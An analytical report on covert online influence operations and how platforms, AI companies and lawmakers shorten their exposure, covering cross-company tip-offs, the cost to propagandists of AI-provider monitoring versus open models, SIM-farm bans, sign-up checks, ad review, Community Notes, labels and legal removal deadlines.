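The investigation into the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank with the invented sovereignty index, is the best recent case of an AI company helping a platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the investigation began with AI-generated social media posts. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The posts appeared on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram, and mostly promoted articles on the institute's website.

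The website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science.

OpenAI passed information to Meta, which then found and removed 24 accounts and Pages. Meta could see parts of the operation that don't appear in OpenAI's description of it, including the Instagram personas and research papers planted on real academic hosting sites under fictitious authors' names.

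It's hard to say how much time the tip saved, because neither company gives dates for the tip, the ban or the removal. The website was registered in February 2025, and Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026. If Meta acted by the end of June, the private tip came at least eight weeks before OpenAI's public report of 25 August. We don't know when, if ever, Meta would have found the network on its own.

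The removal probably prevented very little exposure. The part of the operation on Meta's platforms had only a few hundred followers, whereas one of the ChatGPT users also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The website survived as well. A week after OpenAI's report, Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, noted in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that it was still publishing. Losing ChatGPT was not going to stop it, because OpenAI's models hadn't written the articles.

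OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute has disputed press coverage of the findings.

### Three months that probably weren't a delay

The response to the data-centre campaign looks at first like a failure to share information. OpenAI described the campaign in June 2026, and X announced on 27 August that it had found 200 accounts posting about the same subject. DiResta calls the gap of nearly three months remarkable and says that platforms would once have talked to each other about such a network.

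But X had probably suspended many of the accounts long before OpenAI published anything. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Darren Linvill searched Clemson University's archive of data from suspended X accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. For these accounts, the three months were a delay in telling the public, not in removal.

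OpenAI and X seem to have found the same campaign. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, and both sets of posts combined links to news about a grid operator's capacity auction with AI-made cartoons about who pays for data centres. Two unrelated Chinese operations could have chosen all of these independently, but that seems very unlikely.

The connection to the rest of X's "bot farm" is much weaker. OpenAI thinks its users worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. X named neither the accounts nor an operator, so nobody outside X can tell whether that company also ran the other 199,800 accounts. Linvill identified at least 59 of the 200 accounts that posted about data centres. An archive of suspended accounts would miss any that X left online.

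OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have brought removal forward in this case. Unlike X, though, it explained who was probably behind the posts and how they worked.

The hashtag also shows how much a small clue can help outsiders. In June, Linvill told a reporter that his team "haven't found much" evidence of a Chinese effort on data centres, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). By the end of August, one search term was enough to find dozens of accounts.

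### What X did with Meta's list

On 30 November 2023, Meta published the names of 90 X accounts connected to networks it had just removed from its own platforms. It linked 85 to China, three to Iran and two to Russia. Some of the Chinese network's Facebook posts still contained "RT" and X usernames, apparently because the operators had copied the posts from X without editing them.

Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*, by researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, tracks what happened next.

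| Date | Named accounts removed by X | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 (Meta's list) | – | 90 |
| 16 February 2024 (Washington Post article) | 4 | 86 |
| About 28 February 2024 | 81 more | 5 |
| 25 April 2024 | – | 5 |

X removed 4% of the accounts in the 78 days after Meta named them, and 90% in the 12 days after a newspaper pointed out how few it had removed. In 2026, X also suspended 130 accounts the day after Crikey's story. Bad publicity may therefore be more effective than a competitor's list at getting X to remove accounts, though two cases don't prove it. The Stanford researchers point out that X may have disagreed with Meta, been unable to confirm its findings, or limited the accounts in ways outsiders couldn't see.

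Here too the delay probably did little harm. The Chinese accounts had 5,739 followers between them, or about 67 each, and hardly anyone engaged with their posts. The researchers easily found 21 more accounts that seemed to belong to the network. X suspended 11 of them at about the same time as the others and left ten online, so it apparently didn't use the list to remove every connected account.

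The Russian network had shifted its attention to other platforms. Its "Military Wave" brand had 54 followers on X and 31,230 subscribers on Telegram. Its "People's Press" brand lost its X account but had 13,200 followers on TikTok. The TikTok account had apparently replaced an earlier one that no longer existed. One of its videos had 7.9 million views, but it showed a safari, and most of the account's posts got a few hundred views.

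Influence networks commonly operate across several companies' platforms. Of the 12 networks with audience figures in Meta's August 2026 report, at least seven also operated on X, TikTok, YouTube or Telegram. A platform that removes such a network usually has information that would help the others.

A rough calculation shows how much the response matters. Suppose that a platform working alone would take 240 days on average to find a network, and that a useful lead from outside arrives after 120 days on average. If the two are independent and each is equally likely to come on any given day, the average wait for whichever comes first is

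1/(1/240 + 1/120) = 80 days

If the platform removes the network as soon as it finds it and acts on leads within a day, the network lasts about 81 days on average instead of 240. If the platform waits 90 days to act on each lead, roughly as X did, the network lasts about 130 days. That delay loses almost a third of the time the leads could have saved.

### Why a ban costs operators so little

AI companies can also try to deter operators by catching them and closing their accounts. Musser, whose model of production costs appeared earlier, calculated how much this could add to a propagandist's costs. The increase depends mostly on what other tools the propagandist could use.

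Suppose an AI company detects misuse at a constant rate per generated post and closes the operator's account each time, so a worker has to open a new one. Musser assumes, perhaps generously, that opening a new account takes between half an hour and two hours and costs $6.84 on average. If the company catches one generated post in 1,000 and half of the posts are usable, monitoring adds about 1.4 cents to the cost of each usable post.

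Better detection raises that cost, but only until the operator switches to something cheaper. Let p₁ be the share of usable posts from the monitored model and p₂ the share from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The operator stays with the monitored model as long as

Pλ < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

Here P is the cost of each detection, λ (lambda) is the chance of detection per generated post, and the first bracket is the cost of generating and reviewing one post. A better open model makes the right-hand side smaller, so the operator will tolerate less monitoring.

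In the earlier worked case, a usable post costs 19.6 cents with the monitored model. The table shows the most that monitoring can add before the operator leaves.

| Operator's best alternative | Cost per post of the alternative | Most that monitoring can add per post | Over ten million posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | $0.44 | $0.244 | $2.4 million |
| Open model, 90% as good | $0.218 | $0.022 | $220,000 |
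| Open model, equally good | $0.196 | $0 | $0 |

These figures agree with Musser's own estimates. Perfect monitoring could cost an operator up to about $3.5 million per ten million posts if no open model were available, but would cost less than $250,000 if there were an open model 90% as good.

For short posts, the bottom row is now closer to the truth. In the 2026 tests described earlier, Mistral's small open model complied with propaganda requests nearly twice as often as OpenAI's models. Using those rates for p₂ and p₁ makes the open model cheaper even with no monitoring. This exaggerates the difference, because compliance rates don't measure the quality of the output. Some operators already use open models. CopyCop's websites most likely ran on Meta's open Llama models, and the Chinese programme that targeted Japan's prime minister deliberately used locally installed Chinese ones.

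OpenAI says it can't determine why Chinese operators chose American AI to complain about American AI, which it finds ironic. Some operators may still use ChatGPT because setting up a private model isn't worth the trouble for a small job. Musser estimates that spending $600 to adapt an open model pays off only after about 130,000 posts, if the monitored service catches one post in 1,000. Linvill's search found 90 posts. An open model that works without adaptation would make the 130,000-post threshold much lower, but operators may still choose ChatGPT for convenience. Musser also suspects that propagandists often settle for whatever is easy.

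If larger and more careful campaigns have moved to models that nobody monitors, the campaigns in AI companies' reports are probably smaller and less careful than average.

Musser's penalty covers only the time it takes to open a new AI account. An operator whose AI provider tips off Meta could also lose months of work on personas and Pages. That makes a referral much more damaging than a ban, but it also gives operators a stronger reason to switch to an open model. With the 90% open model in the table, an operator who loses $6.84 per detection should switch once the company catches more than about one generated post in 630. If each detection costs $1,000, that threshold falls to one in 92,000. An effective referral system could therefore drive away the careful operators who are most important to detect.

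### Fewer people to pass leads along

Outsiders used to supply many of the leads, and contributed to more than a third of Facebook's network removals between 2018 and 2020. In its August 2026 report, Meta credits an outside tip for only one of the 12 networks, the Burke Institute. The comparison is weak because Meta disclosed how it found only four of the 12, but several of the organisations that used to pass on leads are certainly gone.

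The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, according to DiResta, who worked there. It has since shut down, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. The Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda, lost its funding. X had largely withdrawn from the industry's information-sharing arrangements by early 2024, the Washington Post reported at the time.

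Researchers have also lost data. Twitter shared its files on the six Chinese and Iranian networks the day before Elon Musk bought the company. In August 2026, X gave the public only a few screenshots. Files like Twitter's usually arrived after a takedown, so losing them doesn't directly slow the removal of the network they cover. But they helped researchers recognise the same operators when they returned or appeared on another platform.

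AI companies could fill part of the gap. Brandt argues that they should publish threat reports regularly, as social media companies learned to do, because they see activity that platforms and governments may miss. The response to Meta's list suggests publishing is not enough if nobody at the other company is responsible for reading the reports.

### Did sharing lead to censorship?

The main objection to sharing leads is that it lets governments suppress lawful speech without passing a law. A government can regulate or investigate a platform, so even a polite tip from an official may feel like an order. If the tip goes through a university first, the pressure is harder to see. If the flagged account belongs to a real person with unpopular views, that person may never learn why the platform removed it or get a chance to object.

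Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary for public diplomacy, makes a version of this charge. DiResta recounts that Rogers released documents in 2026 as proof that the Global Engagement Center was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which Stanford's group started and DiResta helped run.

DiResta replies that the center sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to the election, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth showing to a platform, and the platforms ignored some of what it sent them. None of the tips contained a removal request. Masnick also rejects the charge in *censorship industrial complex*, despite having long criticised attempts to ban disinformation.

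DiResta is defending her own work, but the numbers are specific and the documents are public. They are a good answer to the claim about this one channel, though they can't rule out that officials pressured platforms in other ways. A platform could also understand a message as a request for removal even if it didn't include the word "remove".

The objection is weaker when one company tips off another about fake accounts, as OpenAI did with Meta. No official has to be involved, and the platform can check logins and devices itself to see whether the accounts break its rules on behaviour.

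Even so, exposing a foreign network can be used against people who sincerely hold the same views. In June 2026, a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on alleged foreign campaigns against data centres, Axios reported. A report that accused Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American activists of working together offered little direct evidence, according to Michigan Public, and several of the groups it named denied any Chinese funding or involvement. In a poll that August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. DiResta warns that politicians had begun inflating X's 200 accounts to 200,000, and X has not released the data needed to correct them.

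## Which measures shorten the time people are exposed?

Reviewing ads before they run and automatically removing networks that return can cut exposure time to almost nothing, but mainly when operators repeat what they did before. Most other measures don't speed up removal. Sign-up rules make accounts harder to replace, and reduced distribution, notes and labels make posts that stay online less effective.

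### Phone numbers and SIM farms

Fake accounts usually need a phone number, so several governments have tried to restrict the supply of numbers. The UK now bans SIM farms, which are devices that can use five or more SIM cards to send texts or make calls in bulk (Jackson, 2026, *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*). According to the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business*, possessing or supplying one is an offence unless the person has a good reason or has made proper checks. The penalty is an unlimited fine in England and Wales and £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

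The University of Cambridge dates this law to April 2025, but it was still a bill then. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*, and the ban was due to start six months later. By 3 November, the fraud minister, Lord Hanson, had said the ban was in force.

The ban is only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of its effect. The obvious test is whether British verifications become more expensive in the Cambridge index. A police operation announced alongside the ban led to eight arrests, but that was a fraud case involving stolen card details. SIM farms matter to influence campaigns because they let criminals "create huge numbers of fake online accounts", according to Nick Sharp of the National Crime Agency, quoted in *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026).

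Russia's law is older and much broader. Since 1 September 2025, it has barred people from passing on their mobile number except to close relatives and a few officials, though they can still lend a friend their phone for a quick call. Meduza's *With scams flourishing in wartime Russia, lawmakers crack down* explains that the rules also cover login details and the one-time codes that platforms send by text, which are what verification vendors sell. Fines run from 30,000 to 50,000 roubles (about $380 to $630), and the organiser of a paid scheme can go to prison for up to three years.

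This law did affect the market. Vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers as of September 2025, the University of Cambridge reports, but those operating from Russia still offered numbers from other countries. So a national ban can cut off the local supply, which hinders a network that wants to look Russian on Telegram. It doesn't necessarily stop a campaign that can use foreign numbers, such as one that targets Germans on Facebook.

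If the price rose everywhere, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, an account's activity is worth 50 cents a day and it publishes one unreviewed AI post for two cents. That account would pay for itself in five hours at the British price of ten cents, but it would need more than ten days at the Japanese average of $4.93. Many fake accounts on X and VKontakte don't last that long.

Raising the price of SIM cards is a weak measure because vendors reuse each card on hundreds of platforms. If a $10 card supports 100 verifications, it adds ten cents to the cost of each one, and doubling the card's price would add only another ten cents.

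The crackdown has also hurt ordinary Russians. The country now limits citizens to 20 SIM cards and immigrants to ten, and operators shut down more than seven million connections in early November 2025, according to heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp*. About 6.5 million of those belonged to citizens, and the authorities counted 89,000 citizens over the limit. If those 89,000 people held all 6.5 million connections, they lost an average of more than 70 each, so most of the connections probably weren't anyone's personal phone.

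Blocking the text messages in heise online's headline is harder to defend, since genuine users of Telegram and WhatsApp also need those codes. Such measures also reduce anonymity. One stated aim of the number-transfer ban, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia opens first criminal case under new SIM card transfer law* (2025), is to stop people from using rented SIM cards to get around communication blocks. The defendant in the first case allegedly used fake powers of attorney to sign mobile contracts in companies' names, at 9,000 roubles ($111) a contract, which suggests one way around the rules.

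Singapore passed a law on 9 September 2026 that makes it an offence to buy or supply online accounts for crime, or to lend personal details for creating them (Sun, 2026: *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). Because it is an anti-scam law, it may not apply to a covert political campaign that commits no other crime.

Police can also directly shut down a supplier of the phone numbers used to register fake accounts. On 10 October 2025, European police raided a service whose numbers fraudsters had used to set up almost 50 million of them. They seized 40,000 active SIM cards and took over two websites, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. A raid like this makes new accounts harder to get for a while, but it doesn't remove the ones customers already have.

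### Checks at sign-up and limits on new accounts

Platforms can act without waiting for governments. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues at the NATO centre doubled the number of accounts they registered by hand in 2025, Facebook blocked the new ones, YouTube asked for more phone verification and TikTok temporarily restricted registration from mobile devices. They had no trouble on Bluesky. The checks on the other platforms slowed them down but didn't keep them out, since they still ended up with four publishing accounts on every platform, including Facebook.

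According to Anton Dek of the Cambridge team, a platform may also ban the internet address that a failed sign-up came from. This is a minor problem for an operator with thousands of addresses, and possibly a bigger one for a genuine user who shares the banned address.

A gentler option is to let new accounts in but restrict them for a while, for example by keeping their posts out of recommendations. Suppose a new account gets only a share k of its normal views for the first w days, and the platform removes accounts at a constant rate with mean lifetime τ. If the account would otherwise have drawn the same number of views every day, the limit prevents

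(1 − k)(1 − exp(−w/τ))

of its lifetime views. Take a 30-day limit that cuts views by 90%. If fake accounts last 30 days on average, it prevents 57% of their views. If they last ten days, it prevents 86%, because few of them survive long enough to escape the limit. A restriction on new accounts is therefore worth more on a platform that already removes fakes fairly quickly.

That calculation is only arithmetic, and operators can easily get around a limit based on account age alone by waiting. Such a limit favors operators who stockpile accounts, a practice Meta found in Pakistan. A limit that also required some normal activity would be harder to beat, because operators would have to run the accounts and risk exposing the links between them.

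Any such limit would disadvantage genuine newcomers. Someone who joins a platform during a disaster or a protest to post what they have just seen would reach hardly anyone when it mattered.

### Reviewing ads before they run

Reviewing ads before they run can in principle reduce takedown delay to zero. The best example is Meta's success against Doppelganger's crude, repetitive ads, though the evidence comes from Meta itself.

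The outside test is less encouraging. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They couldn't find one for X, so they bought an ordinary fake account and set it up for advertising. YouTube took the longest to approve their ads, but the campaigns went ahead. The test shows that platforms often fail to detect fake advertisers, but because the ads were non-political, it doesn't show whether the platforms would have detected propaganda.

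This part of the test excluded VKontakte because the platform requires advertisers to go through a complex identity check overseen by the Russian government. The check may well be the most effective barrier, but it also gives the government a say in who can advertise.

Covert networks have found ways past Meta's ad review. The network in France and Spain that spent about $21,400 ran patriotic ads with no political content to attract real followers, then put unpaid political posts in their feeds. Even a perfect review of each ad would have missed the deception, because the ads were harmless and the posts that followed weren't ads. The Russian network in Hungary simply didn't declare its ads as political.

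Checking the advertiser's identity as well as the ad's content would help with both tricks. But it would mean more paperwork and delay for small businesses and campaign groups, and some risk for people who can't safely give their names.

Platforms can also check links in advance. In a fraud case in Taiwan, Meta blocked more than 10,000 web domains that imitated parcel-delivery brands. It compared newly registered domains with patterns it had already seen, and identified some before anyone used them against people on its platforms. The scammers kept registering slightly altered names as fast as Meta blocked the old ones. The same method seems suited to Doppelganger's imitation websites, provided the operators keep choosing names that resemble the originals.

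### Catching networks when they return

After taking down a network, a platform can build what it has learned about the operators' methods into its filters. This shortens the detection delay for the operators' next attempt, though not for the first.

The gain could be large. If a network lasts L days each time and needs g days to come back, it is online for

L/(L + g)

of the time. With g = 30 days, a network that lasts 240 days each time is online 89% of the time. If the platform catches every later version within ten days, this falls to 25%.

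Meta says it uses automated systems and staff for this work, and builds defences against specific campaigns. It reports removing about 9,000 accounts and other assets when one terrorist organisation tried to return. Meta is describing its own successes here, which are easier to count than its misses. Ruposters was one of the misses, and lasted at least six months after it came back.

Operators respond by changing whatever gave them away. Meta says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and Doppelganger's smaller, more varied offshoots fit that description. Each change makes the filter built for the previous version less useful, but it also takes the operators time, and they sometimes lose their best personas.

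These filters are most likely to wrongly catch genuine users who resemble the removed network, for example because they bought a second-hand Page or repost the same articles. Outsiders can't tell how often the filters make this mistake without error rates for each one.

### Showing a post to fewer people during review

A platform that isn't sure about a post can leave it online but show it to fewer people until someone has reviewed it. This makes the response delay less harmful, though it doesn't change takedown latency. It also takes some pressure off reviewers to act quickly. Truong and colleagues point out that very fast removal can mean more mistakes.

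Suppose a filter flags a covert post six hours after publication and the review takes two days. As in the earlier examples, views fade exponentially and the average view comes one day after publication. If the platform does nothing until the review ends, removal prevents only 11% of the post's views. If it also cuts the rate of new views by 80% during the review, the two measures together prevent 64%.

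Under reduced distribution, a genuine post that the filter flags by mistake loses 54% of its views even if the reviewer clears it after two days, unless the platform finds a way to make up for them. In the earlier base-rate example, the first detector flagged about ten genuine accounts for every covert one. If all the posts were equally popular, the platform would suppress more than eight genuine views for every covert view it prevented. With the second test, which raised the share of correct flags to 90%, it would suppress about one genuine view for every 11 covert ones. Reduced distribution is therefore much easier to justify after two independent warning signs than after one.

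Another advantage is that operators learn less from it than from a suspension. Reddit's shadow bans of the Zurich researchers' accounts are an extreme version. But an operator can check from a second account whether a post is visible, or watch the view counts. A genuine user is less likely to check, and may post for weeks without knowing that nobody sees the posts or that there is a decision to appeal.

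### Combining weak measures

None of these measures is reliable alone, but several together might be. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) applied a model inspired by research on infectious disease to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election. The measures it considered included removing posts, slowing their spread, banning accounts and nudging users to share more carefully. It found that the usual proposals were unlikely to work in isolation, but that a combination could reduce misinformation substantially.

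The self-exciting process described earlier suggests why. The table starts with each post directly triggering 0.75 others on average (n\* = 0.75) and shows what happens if each measure reduces n\* by a fifth.

| Measures in use | n\* | Total posts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 4.0 | – |
| One | 0.60 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Two | 0.48 | 1.9 | 52% |
| Three | 0.38 | 1.6 | 59% |

Each measure weakens every later step, so a modest effect on one post becomes a larger effect overall. The second and third measures add less than the first, but the combination works better than any single measure.

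This assumes that the measures work independently and that nobody adapts. Covert operators do adapt, and one change may defeat several measures at once. Old accounts, for instance, get past both sign-up checks and limits on new accounts. Bak-Coleman's team also modelled ordinary viral misinformation, much of which real people spread, rather than a covert network that can keep posting without the public's help.

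A joint operation against fraud came closer to a real trial of combined pressure. In May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups linked to scam centres in Southeast Asia, while Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits and Thai police made 63 arrests. Meta argues that such operations work best when every partner acts at the same time, which is plausible because a scammer who loses only an account can open another the same day. But the operation had no comparison group, and Meta sees signs that pressure has pushed some scam centres into other countries.

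### Notes under posts

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to posts, leaves the post and the account online. Volunteers write the notes, and a note becomes public only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Notes change how many readers believe a post or share it, but a network could have a note under every post and still stay online as long as before.

Notes seem to reduce sharing on the live platform. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* found that a note cut later retweets by almost half. It also made posters 80% more likely to delete the tweet, so notes occasionally get a post removed sooner. Covert operators may be less likely to delete, since they have less reason to be embarrassed than ordinary users.

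Half of all retweets in that study came within five hours and 80% within 16, so a note that halves later sharing prevents about 25% of retweets if it appears at five hours and about 10% if it appears at 16. Both that study and *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* conclude that notes may be too slow to reach posts when they are spreading fastest.

In July 2025, X began a trial that lets AI systems write Community Notes too, with people still rating them. AI can shorten the writing but not the wait for ratings. Suppose a note takes ten hours to write and six more to gather enough ratings. If AI wrote it instantly, the note would appear after six hours instead of 16 and prevent a little under 25% of retweets instead of 10%. But if AI produces far more notes than people can rate, the wait for ratings could grow and offset some of the gain.

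Notes also work better against false claims than against false identities. When a fake Scottish nationalist posts an ordinary opinion about independence, the post contains no false claim for a note to correct. Volunteers decide which notes appear, so operators with enough established accounts have a reason to volunteer.

### Labels for countries and for AI

Labels showing where an account is based deal more directly with false identities. X introduced such labels in late 2025, and the Cambridge team wants other platforms to add them. An American reader who sees that a supposed Texan posts from another continent may well lose interest, even though the account stays online.

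The researchers concede that operators can get around the labels, and many of the vendors they studied sell the means to do so. SIM farms can also route web traffic through mobile networks to disguise its origin. Even an accurate label can mislead. In the network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, a truthful label on an account based in France would have made it look more authentic to its French audience. Exiles and people who use privacy tools may get labels that are wrong, or accurate labels that put them in danger.

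People may believe a label on AI-made media and still find the message convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about policy. Some saw a label attributing the text to an AI, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the text persuaded them.

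That experiment used written arguments, so we can't learn much from it about fake footage, where the harm often depends on people thinking the event happened. A label might have stopped news outlets from republishing the Evin Prison video, but it would have added nothing to Explosive Media's Lego-style cartoons, which viewers could already see were artificial. Operators also have no reason to label their own work, so the platform has to detect it, and readers may then put more trust in whatever it misses. Many genuine users would also get the label because they used AI to tidy up a picture or a paragraph.

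### The measures compared

| Measure | Interval it shortens | Evidence | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on SIM farms and phone numbers | None directly; new accounts become harder to get | Russian numbers disappeared from sale, others did not; too early to judge the UK ban | Less anonymity; lost phone connections |
| Stricter sign-up | None directly; new accounts become harder to get | Live tests; checks slowed researchers more than they stopped them | Failed or delayed registration |
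| Limits on new accounts | Useful part of an account's life | Arithmetic only; operators appear to store aged accounts | Newcomers reach few people |
| Advance review of ads | Whole takedown latency, potentially to zero | Good against repetitive ads by Meta's account; live test got ads from fake accounts through | Delay and identity checks for advertisers |
| Automatic removal of returning networks | Detection delay after the first takedown | Meta's own account, with at least one clear miss | Wrongful removal of similar accounts |
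| Reduced distribution during review | None; less exposure during the response delay | Models | Genuine posts lose views, perhaps without notice |
| Several measures together | Depends on the mix | Model fitted to real tweets; one uncontrolled operation against fraud | Errors from each measure add up |
| Community Notes | Usually none; less sharing | Live data on X; strong effect after a note appears, smaller overall | Mistaken notes; volunteers' time |
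| Country labels | None; less credibility | Mostly asserted; vendors sell ways around them | Risk to exiles; wrong labels |
| AI labels | None; possibly less belief | Survey experiment found no effect on persuasion by text | Suspicion of harmless AI use |

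## Do legal removal deadlines help?

Legal deadlines get platforms to remove illegal posts quickly once someone reports them, but they do little about covert influence networks. The longest delay in removing a network usually comes before anyone reports it, and most of its posts are lawful.

### Five laws

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave platforms 24 hours to remove "obviously illegal" posts and seven days to remove other illegal ones, as Truong and colleagues explain. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced those limits with looser wording that requires platforms to act "expeditiously" against illegal content and handle notices "in a timely manner".

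Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), the EU still gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after they receive an order from a national authority. The order must give reasons and the exact web address. If it contains obvious errors, the hour starts only when the authority has clarified them. The European Commission is evaluating the regulation, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* lists a revision as under deliberation.

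The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, this period starts with a valid request from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* reports that the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing this in May 2026.

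In February 2026 India cut its time limit for removing unlawful content, AI-made or not, from 36 hours to three. The three hours begin with a court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The same amendments require large platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer and label synthetic posts. According to SCC Online (2026), "synthetic" here means realistic audio, images and video, so the labelling requirement doesn't cover AI-written text.

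| Law | What starts the clock | Status | Does it cover a covert network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 24 hours or seven days | Notice to the platform | Replaced by the Digital Services Act | Only its illegal posts |
| EU, one hour | Order from a national authority | In force | Only its terrorist content |
| EU Digital Services Act, no fixed limit | Notice, or the platform's own knowledge | In force | Only its illegal posts, but a separate duty covers manipulation |
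| US, 48 hours | Request from the person shown | In force | Only intimate images |
| India, three hours | Court order or official notice | In force | Only posts that a court or official declares unlawful |

### The clock starts too late

The network behind the Evin Prison video had been posting for 254 days when X received the researchers' list of accounts. A one-hour removal deadline starting then would not have shortened that time.

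Even for terrorist content, most of the delay comes before the one-hour deadline starts. WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), an official Dutch review, found that platforms obeyed almost all of the roughly 330 orders the Dutch authority issued in 2024 and 2025 within the hour, and that the main problem was the time before an order went out. The authority's staff search for material by hand, assess whether it is illegal, and check with the police that removing it won't disrupt an investigation. About three-quarters of the material they flag never leads to an order, because its legality is unclear or it has already disappeared.

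Most covert influence posts would not be found illegal under that assessment. Anyone may argue that Poland should leave the EU or that data centres raise electricity prices. The posts deceive readers about who is making the argument, which usually breaks a platform's rules rather than the law. The EU regulation also excludes "polemic or controversial views" in public debate from its definition of terrorist content.

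India's labelling rules address the deception more directly. A realistic AI photo of an invented person seems to fit their definition of synthetic media, so a fake persona's profile picture might need a label. But an operator can lie when the platform asks whether the picture is AI-generated, and a persona with no photo that posts only AI-written comments falls outside the definition.

Deadlines would be most useful against a platform that ignores good leads. X left 86 of the 90 accounts on Meta's 2023 list online for 78 days, and a 24-hour limit would have removed nearly all of that delay. But the limit would apply only if the law covered false identities, and platforms would then have a day to decide whether a stranger is who they claim to be. Operators could also abuse a short deadline, because platforms would have less time to identify false complaints like those the Chinese programme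 that targeted Japan's prime minister filed against dissidents' accounts.

### Do deadlines make platforms faster?

A platform that must respond within an hour needs someone on duty at night, and it can't leave reports in a queue behind more profitable work. According to eucrim, a European criminal law journal, the one-hour rule reflects a belief that terrorist content does most harm in its first hours. That matches the earlier evidence on how quickly people view posts.

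The Dutch compliance figures are good evidence that large platforms can meet a very short deadline. WODC found that these platforms generally have systems for doing so, while smaller providers may struggle. Providers with no office or representative in Europe are hard to reach.

It's less clear that the deadline itself makes platforms act. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) shows that German police issued 245 removal orders in 2025, down from 482 the year before. The regulator attributes the fall to platforms removing more material after an informal request, which the police usually send first. Those requests have no one-hour limit, although platforms know an order may follow.

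Platforms' own figures also don't show whether they slowed down when Germany's 24-hour rule ended. In the 2022 national reports, 80% of removals happened within 24 hours of notice. The 2024 EU reports give only a median time of under a day, so the share removed within 24 hours could have fallen to just over half.

### Why platforms remove too much

Deadlines usually come with penalties for leaving illegal posts online but not for removing lawful ones. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs a platform $1 in lost goodwill and appeals, while missing the deadline on an illegal post costs an average of $50 in fines. If q is the chance that a post is illegal, removing it is cheaper when

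50q > 1 − q

which is true for any q above about 2%. A platform that followed this rule would remove a post that it was 97% sure was lawful. With more time, reviewers could resolve some of that doubt, but a short deadline forces them to decide while they are still unsure. The US law lowers the cost of mistakes further, because it protects platforms that comply from liability even if the images they remove turn out to be lawful, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

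In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the removal deadlines in the Avia law on online hate. According to Truong and colleagues' summary of the ruling, the law violated freedom of expression because it is often not obvious whether a post is illegal, and the deadlines did not let platforms wait for a judge to decide.

That objection is weaker against the EU's one-hour rule, because an authority has to assess the material and give reasons before the hour begins. The authority isn't necessarily a court, but the platform and the user can both challenge the order. They can also ask the authority in the platform's home country to review it, and that authority must decide within 72 hours.

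### Evidence of wrongful removal

Comment data from the Future of Free Speech project, which Truong and colleagues reproduce, can't show how many lawful comments disappeared because of the NetzDG's deadline. In two weeks of summer 2023, 99.7% of the German Facebook comments that disappeared were lawful, as were 98.9% of those on YouTube. But in France, which had no such deadline after the court ruling, the figures were still 92% and 88%. Platforms may have removed many lawful comments for breaking their own rules, and authors or page owners could have deleted others.

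Meta's worldwide error rate for removals is hard to interpret. The company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If they posted 200 billion, that could mean up to 200 million mistakes. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, which a user whose post was removed would want to know.

WODC found no sign that the Dutch authority systematically orders the removal of lawful material, but nobody has appealed against an order, so no court has reviewed its decisions. Any errors may also affect some groups more than others. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right material often gets less scrutiny.

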